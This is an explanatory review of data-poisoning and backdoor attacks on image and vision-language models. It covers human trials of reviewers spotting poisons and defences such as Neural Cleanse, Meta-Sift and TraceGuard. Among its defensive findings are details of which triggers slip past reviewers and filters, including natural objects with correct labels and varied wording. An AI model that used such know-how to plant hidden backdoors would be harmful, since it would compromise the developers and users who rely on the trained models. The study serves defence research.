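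The same calculation changes how the *Hide and Seek* trial looks. These values of d′ and c are approximate because they come from averages over many attacks and datasets:

| What the viewer had for comparison | Attack pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 75.9% | 5.2% | 2.3 | 0.46 |
| Three clean pictures from the dataset | 62.2% | 12.5% | 1.5 | 0.42 |
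| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% | 1.2 | 0.13 |

Seeing three clean examples made people better at telling attack pictures from clean ones. People who saw no examples caught more attack pictures, but only because they flagged more pictures of both kinds.

People's accounts of how readily they call a picture AI-generated can be misleading. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, 89% of the people who judged sensitive scenes said that they leaned towards "AI-generated" when they could not decide, but their answers leaned towards "real". They called only 40% of the generated pictures and 21% of the real ones AI-generated, which gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about 0.5. Perhaps they seldom felt undecided, so the leaning they reported rarely affected their answers.

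### Painted cars on simulated roads

Many researchers call their attacks natural without testing this on people. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, surveyed 48 attacks that alter real objects to fool models that are already trained. Twenty of the papers emphasised that their attack looked natural or stealthy, but 11 of those reported no experiment to support this and only five tested it on people.

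Li and colleagues built the PAN dataset to make such tests more consistent. It contains 2,688 pictures of cars in a driving simulator. Some cars were plain, some had harmless painted designs, and the rest had patterns from one of five attacks. The researchers varied the lighting, distance, background and camera angle. Each of 126 participants looked at 320 pictures for 2.5 seconds each while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then rated each picture's naturalness from 1 to 5.

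| Car | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Plain | 3.93 |
| Harmless painted design | 2.85 |
| MeshAdv | 2.77 |
| UPC | 2.48 |
| AdvCam | 2.44 |
| DAS | 2.30 |
| CAMOU | 2.13 |

The best attack scored 1.16 points below a plain car but only 0.08 below a car with a harmless design, so most of its apparent unnaturalness came from having an unusual paint job at all. A trial that compared it only with plain cars would mostly measure how people react to unusual paint jobs.

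Pictures also looked more natural in brighter light, from further away and from certain angles, and the choice of viewing conditions could improve an attack's rating by up to 35%. The background had no significant effect. UPC looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam looked more natural at 10 metres and from two of the four directions around the car. A trial with only a few pictures could easily have ranked the two attacks in the wrong order.

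Three of the attacks hide their pattern in a picture painted on the car. Using a cat instead of the original bird, cartoon character or smiley face raised the attacks' ratings by 5% to 8%. Li and colleagues suspected that the picture's relation to the car affects the ratings, and a further user study supported this.

People rated attacked cars as less natural when their gaze was more concentrated or stayed more on the vehicle. Looking more closely may help people notice the pattern, or strange patterns may attract attention.

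PAN shows how strongly context affects ratings, but it is weak evidence of how many poisons would pass a review. The pictures came from a simulator, and even the plain cars scored only 3.93 out of 5 for naturalness. People rated the pictures but didn't decide whether to keep them.

### Forty-eight professional labellers

Zeng and colleagues ran the trial that most resembles a dataset review. They made 16 poisoned datasets from CIFAR-10, each using a different attack and containing 1,000 pictures, 10% of them poisoned. They recruited 48 professional labellers from three companies and gave each dataset to three of them, so each labeller saw only one. The labellers saw each picture with its label and judged whether the picture was clean and matched the label.

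| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poisons missed | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3% | 2.7 |
| Label and picture | 10 | 10.8% | 2.6 |
| Picture only | 5 | Over 86% | 0.25 |

Labellers also flagged 9.13% of the clean pictures, and the last column uses that average throughout.

Labellers seem to have caught the poisons almost entirely by their wrong labels, since they caught about as many when only the label was wrong as when the picture also contained a trigger. The ten attacks in the second row included WaNet's warp and Refool's reflections, but those pictures also had wrong labels, so the trial doesn't show whether anyone noticed the warp or the reflections. Wrong labels are also easy to spot in CIFAR-10, because its classes are as different as frogs and lorries. A dog labelled as the wrong breed would be harder to spot.

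For the picture-only attacks, a dataset of 1,000 pictures has 100 poisons and 900 clean pictures. The expected numbers of flags are

100 × 14% = 14 true flags
900 × 9.13% ≈ 82 false flags

Only about one flag in seven is correct. If the developer removed every flagged picture, 86 poisons would remain among 904 pictures, so the poisoning rate would fall from 10% to 9.5%. If the poisons were wrongly labelled, the same review would remove 89 of them and cut the rate to about 1.3%.

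A lower poisoning rate makes the flags even less useful. If a dataset of 100,000 pictures contained 100 picture-only poisons and the labellers behaved the same way, they would raise about 9,100 false alarms and catch 14 poisons.

Zeng and colleagues describe the 86% miss rate as close to random guessing, because someone who flagged one picture in ten at random would miss 90% of the poisons. Labellers did slightly better, flagging 14% of the poisons and 9% of the clean pictures.

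This is strong evidence that people can miss poisons with correct labels, but not that they would miss visible ones. Three of the five picture-only attacks were versions of Narcissus, which adds patterns of noise. The others were Hidden Trigger and the label-consistent attack, which also rely largely on faint changes. None of the five added an ordinary object, a reflection or a colour cast. CIFAR-10's photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so a flower beside a dog might look like a small red smudge. Zeng and colleagues suggest testing the effect of image resolution.

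### Accepting or rejecting pictures with logos

*Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which the change was visible and the task was close to a reviewer's. The poisoned images contain a company's logo, so that an image generator trained on them will add the logo without being asked. The behaviour needs no trigger, so this isn't a backdoor.

Participants were asked to imagine preparing a training dataset and warned that somebody might have manipulated some of the pictures. Each person saw 25 poisons and 25 originals, one at a time with their captions. They accepted or rejected each picture and gave a reason for every rejection, such as manipulation, bad quality or a mismatch with the caption.

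People rarely flagged logos that the attack had blended into the scene, but easily caught logos pasted at random places. Both changes are visible, so the difference came from how well the logo fitted the picture. All 25 poisons showed the same logo, but most participants apparently either didn't notice the repetition or didn't find it suspicious.

There are two reasons for caution. The original pictures were tarot cards and images made by Midjourney, so participants may have had weaker expectations than they would for photographs. Also, the reported detection rate counts only pictures that participants rejected as manipulated. A poison rejected for poor quality would also leave the dataset, so the total rejection rate for poisons and originals would better measure whether the poisons pass review.

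### Six attacks rated by 346 people

*SCOOTER* provides the strongest evidence that large changes often look wrong. Participants had to pass a colour vision test, read about common ways of modifying pictures, and then identify the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. In the main task, each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered by a single attack, on a scale from −2 (modified) to +2 (real). Six extra items were used to detect people who weren't paying attention.

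The table also gives GPT-4o's average rating of the altered pictures and a combined automatic quality score, where higher means better apparent quality. The first three attacks change colours, and the others use diffusion models, a type of image generator.

| Attack | People: altered | People: real | GPT-4o: altered | Quality points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | −1.06 | 0.92 | −0.91 | 16 |
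| cAdv | −1.67 | 0.92 | −1.41 | 18 |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | 1.03 | −1.50 | 29 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 1.00 | −1.51 | 17 |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 14 |
| ACA | −1.16 | 0.72 | −0.63 | 11 |

No attack came near the 0.2-point margin for equivalence. The simple hue and saturation shift beat both of the more carefully designed colour attacks, cAdv and Natural Color Fool. Its changes tended to be subtle and greyish, whereas cAdv added distinctive patches of colour and Natural Color Fool often strongly recoloured the whole picture.

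The diffusion attacks left other faults. DiffAttack often made textures unrealistically smooth or damaged written text, and ACA tended to draw the main object abstractly, with little detail behind it. AdvPP looked the most genuine, though it slightly sharpened edges and deformed some background objects. However, it fooled the classifier on only 8% of pictures, while Natural Color Fool, which looked the least genuine, fooled it on 92%.

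Subtler alterations also made people doubt real photographs. Real pictures received average ratings between 0.92 and 1.03 when shown alongside four of the attacks, but only 0.72 alongside ACA and 0.59 alongside AdvPP. People also took over eight seconds per picture in those two groups, compared with six or seven in the others. A reviewer who knows that a dataset contains subtle poisons might therefore work more slowly and discard more clean pictures.

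### Where GPT-4o and quality scores went wrong

Fazlija and colleagues tested two cheaper substitutes for human trials. Rating one attack's pictures with GPT-4o would cost at most about $5, compared with about £215 for a study with people. GPT-4o gave positive ratings to 96% of the real photographs and negative ratings to 89% to 95% of the altered pictures from four of the attacks. But it gave negative ratings to only 61% of ACA's pictures and 29% of AdvPP's. On average it rated AdvPP's pictures as more likely real than modified, while people rated them as more likely modified. It was therefore least reliable on the most convincing pictures, where a second opinion would help most. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better.

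Jang and colleagues got a similar result. GPT-4o rejected the blended logos slightly more often than people did, but it rejected unaltered pictures about as often.

The quality scores were misleading because they ranked the attacks in nearly the opposite order from people. Natural Color Fool, which recolours pictures, scored best by a wide margin. Most of these scores compare whole collections of pictures using a neural network's representation of each one. Recolouring leaves a picture's shapes and layout in place, which may be why the representations of those pictures were so similar to those of real ones.

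Unequal numbers of pictures may also have distorted the comparison. Natural Color Fool produced more than 2,700 successful pictures and AdvPP about 240. One of the measures, the Fréchet distance, tends to be worse for smaller collections. The reversal might be less extreme with equal numbers, though this doesn't make the scores a better guide to naturalness.

### Why the trials disagree

Labellers missed most of the picture-only poisons from Zeng and colleagues, and participants rarely flagged the blended logos from Jang and colleagues. People rejected the altered pictures in *SCOOTER* much more often. Some of this gap comes from differences in how the pictures were altered, but participants' tasks also differed between trials.

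Participants in *SCOOTER* had just practised finding edits, and their only task was to look for more. Routine reviewers instead check whether images match their labels. Zeng and colleagues also warned their labellers about poisons, but gave them labels to check as well, which may have drawn attention away from faint patterns. This may partly explain why the labellers caught so few noise-based poisons, while viewers in *Hide and Seek*, who were looking for suspicious pictures, flagged most of them.

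The hardened classifier in *SCOOTER* may also have forced uglier changes than a poisoner needs, since a poisoner usually has no trained classifier to overcome. The failures show that attacks described as natural can look unnatural to people, but they don't establish a limit on how natural a poison can look.

Half the pictures in most of these trials were altered, and that affects how ready people are to flag. Consider a reviewer with a d′ of 2, close to what Kim and Kim's participants achieved if they made both kinds of mistake equally often. If the reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible, the best setting for c is

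c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the share of pictures that are poisoned.

| Share poisoned | Poisons caught | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer can tell poisons from clean pictures equally well in every row. The catch rate falls from 84% to 10% because a doubtful picture is much more likely to be clean when poisons are rare. A developer who considers a missed poison far worse than a lost clean picture can ask reviewers to flag pictures more readily, but at a poisoning rate of 1%, catching 84% of the poisons would again mean discarding 16% of the clean pictures.

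The fooling rate expected from guessing also depends on the design. When people must pick the one poison from a group of k pictures, it is 1 − 1/k, so it is 80% for the groups of five in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*. With this design, how readily people call a picture suspicious cannot affect the result, because everybody has to pick exactly one. But real reviewers don't know in advance how many of the pictures are poisoned.

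If half the pictures are poisons, people who guess on yes-or-no answers have an error rate of 50%, no matter how often they flag pictures. If only 10% are poisons, a person who never flags anything is wrong 10% of the time. An overall error rate therefore means little unless the trial also reports the share of poisons, how often people flagged poisons, and how often they flagged clean pictures.

Presentation matters too, since the cAdv study showed pictures in pairs and *SCOOTER* showed them one at a time.

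### What a fair trial would need

None of the trials combines the conditions of a real review:

| Trial | Label or text shown | People warned | Share altered | Clean pictures with a similar feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 10% | No |
| Jang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 50% | No |
| Fazlija and colleagues | No | Yes | 50% | No |
| *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* | Not mentioned | Yes | 20% | No |
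| *WaNet* | Not mentioned | Yes | 50% | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Not mentioned | Yes | 50% | Yes |

A fair trial would show reviewers each picture with its label, caption, or question and answer, and give them their usual instructions, with no mention of poisons. Researchers could hire them for an ordinary quality check and explain the real purpose afterwards. Comparing them with a second group who had been warned about poisons would show how much the warning helps.

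The clean pictures need to include filters and objects similar to those in the poisons. If the poisons have a yellow tint, some clean pictures should too, for the same reason that PAN needed cars with harmless designs. Comparing tinted poisons with tinted clean pictures shows whether the edit itself looks fake, but testing whether the poisons are unsuspicious requires comparing them with all the clean pictures, with tints as common as they are in the real dataset. The two results can differ if tints are rare.

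Reviewers should decide whether to keep or discard each picture, and every poison they discard should count as caught, whatever their reason. The trial should also cover many subjects and viewing conditions. Some reviewers should see enough of the dataset to notice that the same flower keeps appearing.

Realistic poisoning rates make a trial larger, but still feasible. Suppose reviewers discard 10% of clean pictures, and researchers want to show that they discard poisons at most five percentage points more often. If the true rates are equal, the researchers need about 310 judgments of poisons, by a standard calculation with a 5% significance level and 90% power. At a poisoning rate of 1%, that means about 31,000 judgments in total, or roughly 52 hours of work at six seconds each. Fazlija and colleagues collected a similar number of ratings, 34,600. The real number needed would be higher than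 31,000, because judgments by the same person or of the same picture are not independent.

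## What automated checks can find that reviewers miss

A program that compares every photograph in a dataset may find that a red flower keeps appearing with the same label, even if each photograph looks innocent. An attacker can't avoid this repetition entirely, because a model learns a backdoor only if the trigger appears with the attacker's chosen answer often enough. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use an approximate analysis of training to argue that the effect of a set of poisons depends on how often their shared pattern occurs and how strongly they push the model in the same direction.

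Suppose a dataset has 100,000 photographs of dogs, of which 2,000 have the label "Maltese". A red flower appears in 1% of all the photographs but in 20% of those labelled "Maltese". If flowers had nothing to do with breed, the numbers would be close:

2,000 × 1% = 20 flowers expected
2,000 × 20% = 400 flowers found

Of the 1,000 pictures with a flower, 40% are labeled "Maltese", compared with 2% of all the pictures, so the flower is 20 times as common with that label as in the dataset as a whole. About 390 poisons, or 0.4% of the dataset, would be enough to produce this pattern. A reviewer who looked at 1,000 random pictures would see about ten with a flower, four of them labeled "Maltese", and would probably not connect them.

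Once someone suspects that a particular object, such as a flower, is the trigger, it is easy to count the images that contain it. Automated checks usually have to work without a known trigger, so they look for indirect signs of poisoning, each of which depends on an assumption about the attack.

### Looking inside a trained model

Some checks train a model on the suspect data and examine how it represents each picture. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) describes two of them. Activation clustering tries to divide the pictures in a class into two groups, based on the numbers each picture produces in the network's last layer, and removes the smaller group. Spectral signatures finds the main direction in which those numbers vary and removes the 15% of pictures that score highest along it. Both methods rely on the network representing poisons differently from clean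 pictures.

Neural Cleanse looks for the trigger instead. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model put every picture in that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the method reports a backdoor. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the attacker's class, and that the search takes longer when there are more classes. STRIP checks pictures when the model is in use. It blends each picture with random clean ones and flags it as suspicious if the model's prediction hardly changes.

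Wenger and colleagues tested all four on their face-recognition models, which they had backdoored by poisoning 25% of the data, with real accessories as triggers. The table shows the share of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse detected and the share of poisoned or triggered pictures that the other three detected.

| Accessory | Neural Cleanse | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | STRIP |
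|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Activation clustering had a false positive rate of 58% to 74% and was no better than guessing. Removing the images that spectral signatures flagged and retraining the model lowered attack success by less than 2%.

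Wenger and colleagues found that pictures with and without the accessories activated many of the same neurons, perhaps because networks already represent real objects such as sunglasses. They also suggest that STRIP failed because a real accessory, unlike a bright digital pattern, becomes hard to see when another picture is blended over it.

The test was also difficult for activation clustering because the poisons made up roughly three quarters of the target person's pictures. Even if the method had separated the two groups perfectly, it would have removed the clean minority. It might have worked better at a lower poisoning rate. Spectral signatures has also failed against a warping attack. When *WaNet* applied it to 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped pictures, the warped ones did not stand out, although the attacker had controlled that model's training.

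People can help with the search for a trigger. *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) describes a tool that alters pictures until a noise-resistant version of the classifier gets them wrong. With a poisoned classifier, the altered pictures often contain dense patches of colour related to the trigger. A person can pick out a patch, paste it onto other pictures and see whether the classifier's answers change.

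Fifteen people with basic knowledge of machine learning, split into three groups of five, tried to identify poisoned classifiers. The group using the full tool was right 89% of the time, the group using a simpler version 68%, and the group who saw only which parts of clean pictures mattered to the classifier 52%. Patches chosen with the full tool changed poisoned classifiers' answers 97% of the time and clean classifiers' answers 6% of the time. The exact accuracies are uncertain because the groups were small, but the gap between 97% and 6% is large. Sun and colleagues tested only patch triggers and say that their method does not directly apply to filters, warps or reflections.

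### Object triggers against five defences

Other defences try to prevent the backdoor during training or remove it afterwards. Anti-backdoor learning relies on a model learning a trigger faster than it learns real objects. After a few passes through the data, the method sets aside the examples with unusually low loss, continues training without them, and finally trains the model to misclassify the examples it set aside.

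Wang and colleagues tested this and four other defences on their edited dog photographs, with 5% of the training data poisoned. Adversarial neuron pruning and fine-pruning remove neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, and fine-pruning then trains the network further on clean data. Another method, labelled DDE in the results, looks for neurons with unusual patterns of activity. I-BAU repeatedly constructs a possible trigger, adds it to clean pictures, and trains the model to give the correct answer anyway. The table shows the attack success rates, with a black-and-white patch for comparison.

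| Defence | Red flower | Harness | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 89.7% | 99.6% |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 64.7% | 73.9% | 1.9% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 16.2% | 60.2% | 0.0% |
| DDE | 87.8% | 86.8% | 5.4% |
| Fine-pruning | 18.4% | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| I-BAU | 16.4% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Every defence reduced the patch's success rate to about 6% or less. I-BAU was the only defence that reduced an object's success rate that far, and it did so only for the harness.

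A patch that looks the same in every picture is easy to learn, so the poisoned pictures soon have a low loss. The flowers vary from picture to picture, so the model has to learn what they have in common, which probably takes longer. A defence that looks for early low loss would then set aside the wrong pictures. Pruning may have a similar problem if the neurons that respond to a harness also help the model recognise dogs.

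Poisons can also defeat these defences for reasons other than natural appearance. After DDE, WaNet's warp still had a success rate of 98.3%, and one kind of faint noise had 99.4%.

A defense can lower the attack success rate and still leave the model inaccurate, which a developer who measured only attack success would miss. After I-BAU, the harness made the model answer "Maltese dog" only 1.4% of the time, but the model identified the correct breed in 51.2% of the pictures with a harness. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 90.1% to 79.2%.

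### How Meta-Sift finds clean pictures

Many defences need a set of pictures known to be clean, and even a few poisons in that set can make the defences fail. Zeng and colleagues found that I-BAU reduced a patch backdoor's success rate to 12.6% when it had 1,000 clean pictures, but the rate was 81.8% when eight of the 1,000 were poisons. One detector that normally caught almost every poison caught only 3% when one of its 100 supposedly clean pictures was a poison.

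Meta-Sift searches a poisoned dataset for a clean sample. It assumes that a model trained only on clean examples will do badly on poisons. Suppose 100 pictures have the label "Maltese", but ten of them show poodles beside red flowers. A model trained on the 90 real Malteses might give "Maltese" a probability of 5% for each poodle, a loss of −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If the training set included some of the poodles, the model could learn to associate the flowers with the label and give "Maltese" a probability of 90% for the remaining poodles, a loss of about 0.1. A split that produces a high loss on the held-out pictures therefore tends to keep the poisons out of the training set.

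Let D be the dataset, B the part used for training, and L(θ, z) the loss of a model with weights θ on example z. Meta-Sift aims to choose B so as to

maximise Σ L(θ*(B), z) over all z in D but not in B

where θ*(B) is the θ that minimises Σ L(θ, z) over all z in B

B must contain the same number of pictures from each class and at least a fraction 1 − ε of the whole dataset, where ε is the largest fraction that could be poisoned. Zeng and colleagues assume that poisons are the minority, so ε is 0.5.

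Trying every possible split would take far too long, so Meta-Sift gives each picture a weight v between 0 and 1 instead of putting it wholly inside or outside B. It then looks for weights that

maximise Σ (1 − vᵢ) L(θ*(v), zᵢ)

where θ*(v) minimises Σ vᵢ L(θ, zᵢ)

A small second network computes each picture's weight from its loss. After a first pass over all the data, training alternates between the two networks. Meta-Sift makes a trial update to the classifier, uses the result to adjust the weighting network, and then updates the classifier with the new weights. It repeats the process with different random seeds. The resulting models score randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copies of each picture. Meta-Sift then averages the scores and keeps the highest-scoring pictures in each class.

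On CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 pictures as clean under each of 12 attacks, and none of them was a poison. It took about 500 seconds. A method based on spectral signatures picked between 0.2 and 1.7 times as many poisons as random selection would, and one based on early loss picked between 0.7 and 7.3 times as many. Meta-Sift's samples also contained no poisons in tests on three ten-class subsets of ImageNet, or when attackers who knew the method altered their poisons to look cleaner to it.

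This makes Meta-Sift useful for supplying other defences with clean samples. On German traffic signs, I-BAU with a Meta-Sift sample cut a patch backdoor's success rate from 97.4% to 10.7%, whereas a random sample left it at 96.6%. But the method reliably selects only about 5% of a dataset, which is too little to train a good model, and the poisons remain in the other 95%.

None of the 12 attacks used an ordinary object as its trigger. Meta-Sift would probably exclude poodles labelled "Maltese", since a wrong label raises the loss. If the attacker instead collected photos of real Malteses beside red flowers, a model trained on other Malteses would recognise the dogs easily, so the photos would have low loss and Meta-Sift might select them as clean. Meta-Sift did pass its three tests with correctly labelled poisons, but those poisons relied largely on noise or other faint changes.

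### Filters for pictures with text

For pictures with captions or answers, a developer can check whether the picture and the text match. A common score for this uses CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers. *VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method in which a vision-language model is given questions about the picture and its answers are compared with the attached text.

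TraceGuard compares examples with one another, using CLIP to find each one's ten nearest neighbours by picture and by text. A doctored picture of a healthy meal might have junk food among its nearest pictures, while its caption is closest to captions about healthy food. TraceGuard also looks for phrases that recur across the dataset and checks whether deleting one makes the text fit better with the texts of similar pictures. It combines these measurements into several rankings, looks for examples near the top of more than one, and uses the data to decide how many to remove.

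Li and colleagues tested these filters on 19 attacks. The table shows the share of poisons each filter removed in four of those attacks, and the averages for all 19.

| Attack | CLIP score | VDC | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the picture | 97.4% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Shadowcast | 0% | 14.0% | 100% |
| BadSem | 13.2% | 32.4% | 99.2% |
| CBV | 7.6% | 8.0% | 90.0% |
| Average, poisons removed | 36.5% | 46.9% | 98.4% |
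| Average, clean examples removed | 4.6% | 23.0% | 5.4% |

The agreement checks mostly failed on Shadowcast and CBV, as expected when the text is true. More surprisingly, VDC missed two thirds of BadSem's poisons, even though they contain a contradiction that ordinary vision-language models can detect. A general check for agreement therefore can't replace checking whether the thing mentioned in the question is in the picture.

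TraceGuard did much better, but removing most of the poisons doesn't always stop an attack. It removed 91.3% of the poisons in ToxicTextCLIP, an attack on captions, but the attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time. The CBV result is also weak evidence about stopping a working backdoor, because CBV succeeded only 4.4% of the time in this experiment even without a defence.

TraceGuard also has trouble with rare poisons. In tests of one attack, it missed the poisons at all four poisoning rates below 5%. An attacker who knows about the filter can also weaken it by varying the wording. With two alternative phrasings, the share of poisons removed in another attack fell to 12.7%, and attack success after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

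Another kind of filter examines how a fine-tuned model responds to each training example. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) describes an earlier method that looks for unusual patterns in the parts of the input the model weights most heavily. Its tests used a small black square in the centre of the picture, which does not resemble a natural object.

*Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that tracks the model's predictions over the first five words or word fragments of its answer. The filter also removes the picture or the text and measures how much the predictions change. It treats an example as suspicious if the model keeps giving the same answer without the evidence it should need. With triggers that required both a picture feature and a text feature, attacks succeeded 5.2% of the time after this filter, compared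 with 81.3% after the earlier one.

The newer filter needs some clean examples for comparison. It also needs harmless examples with noise or other alterations to avoid false alarms. Meta-Sift might be able to supply the clean ones, but Zeng and colleagues tested it only on image classification.

### Cows on grass

Innocent data can show the same pattern as the flowers. Suppose 2% of the photographs in another dataset show cows, and grass appears in 4% of all the photographs but in 80% of those with cows. Grass is then 20 times as common in photographs with cows as in the whole dataset, and 40% of the photographs with grass show a cow, the same ratios as in the flower example. A program that flagged the Malteses on this evidence would also flag the cows.

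Deleting the cows on grass would leave mostly cows in barns and on roads, and the model might then fail to recognise a cow in a field. A person can see why cows and grass go together, but a medical or satellite dataset may contain equally innocent associations that only a specialist would recognise.

Khaddaj and colleagues built a defence on the assumption that a backdoor's trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output changes when the training set gains one more example with that feature. In eight experiments on CIFAR-10, they removed the most suspicious 10% or 20% of the examples and retrained the model. Accuracy on triggered pictures rose from as little as 11% without the defence to between 83% and 85% with it.

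But each experiment required training 100,000 models, and the defence removes a fixed share of the data even when none of it is poisoned. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) also reports natural backdoor features in pretrained vision-language models, so even finding a working trigger in a finished model doesn't prove that anyone attacked it.

TraceGuard also removes clean examples. On datasets with no poisons, it removed 5% to 10% of the examples when they all came from one source and 20% when they came from several. Li and colleagues warn against treating a removal as proof that a contributor meant harm.

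A defense with a mathematical guarantee does not have to decide which features are malicious. Levine and Feizi's defense trains many models on separate parts of the data and combines their answers, so a limited number of poisons cannot change the result. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that this defense can guarantee protection against only a small number of poisons without losing too much accuracy. Many useful features appear in only a few examples, and dividing the data makes those features harder to learn.

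### Where the pictures came from

Records of where the pictures came from can help explain a suspicious pattern. If the 400 flower pictures came from hundreds of unrelated photographers over ten years, the pattern is more likely to be innocent. If 380 came from one account in the same week, somebody should investigate, although the account might belong to a Maltese breeder who has a flower garden.

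TraceGuard removed more clean data from the mixed dataset, perhaps because each source had its own subjects and caption style. A developer whose records show the source of every example could filter each source separately and might lose less clean data. But an attacker who spread the poisons across many accounts would leave only a few in each source, where they would be harder to detect.

A record of origin also cannot establish that a picture is safe. If an attacker photographs a real dog beside a real flower to use as a poison, the record can accurately show that the photograph is unedited. A matching hash does not establish safety either, because the file may have been a poison from the start.

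### Combining checks with people

People and programs tend to miss different poisons. The labellers recruited by Zeng and colleagues caught about nine in ten wrongly labelled poisons, so it is worth having people check labels and text when the dataset is small enough. Programs are better suited to comparing examples across the whole dataset and can pass suspicious groups to a reviewer.

In the dataset of 100,000 dog pictures, a filter that worked as well as TraceGuard does on average would flag about 394 of the 400 poisons and 5,400 clean pictures. Only about 7% of the flagged pictures would be poisons, but a reviewer could check them all in about five hours at three seconds each. The real result could be much worse, because poisons make up only 0.4% of this dataset and TraceGuard has missed rare poisons before.

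The reviewer should see the flagged pictures grouped by shared feature or phrase, alongside ordinary pictures from the same class. If the pictures in one group share a flower that appears mainly with one breed, for example, the reviewer can ask why and check where the pictures came from.

The developer can then test the suspicion by adding red flowers to pictures of other dogs and checking whether the model answers "Maltese". The test should also include photos of dogs with real flowers, since edited objects and real ones can have different effects. If the answers change, the developer can remove the flower pictures, retrain the model and repeat the test. This is worth doing even if the flower was not an attack, because a model that mistakes a poodle beside a flower for a Maltese is still wrong.

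But no single check is enough. When attackers use several backdoors at once, removing one may leave the others in place, and *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* found failures in every defence it tested against such combined attacks. The labellers' results, TraceGuard's tests and the study by Sun and colleagues give some support to the individual steps, but none of these experiments tested the whole procedure on poisons with ordinary objects and correct labels.
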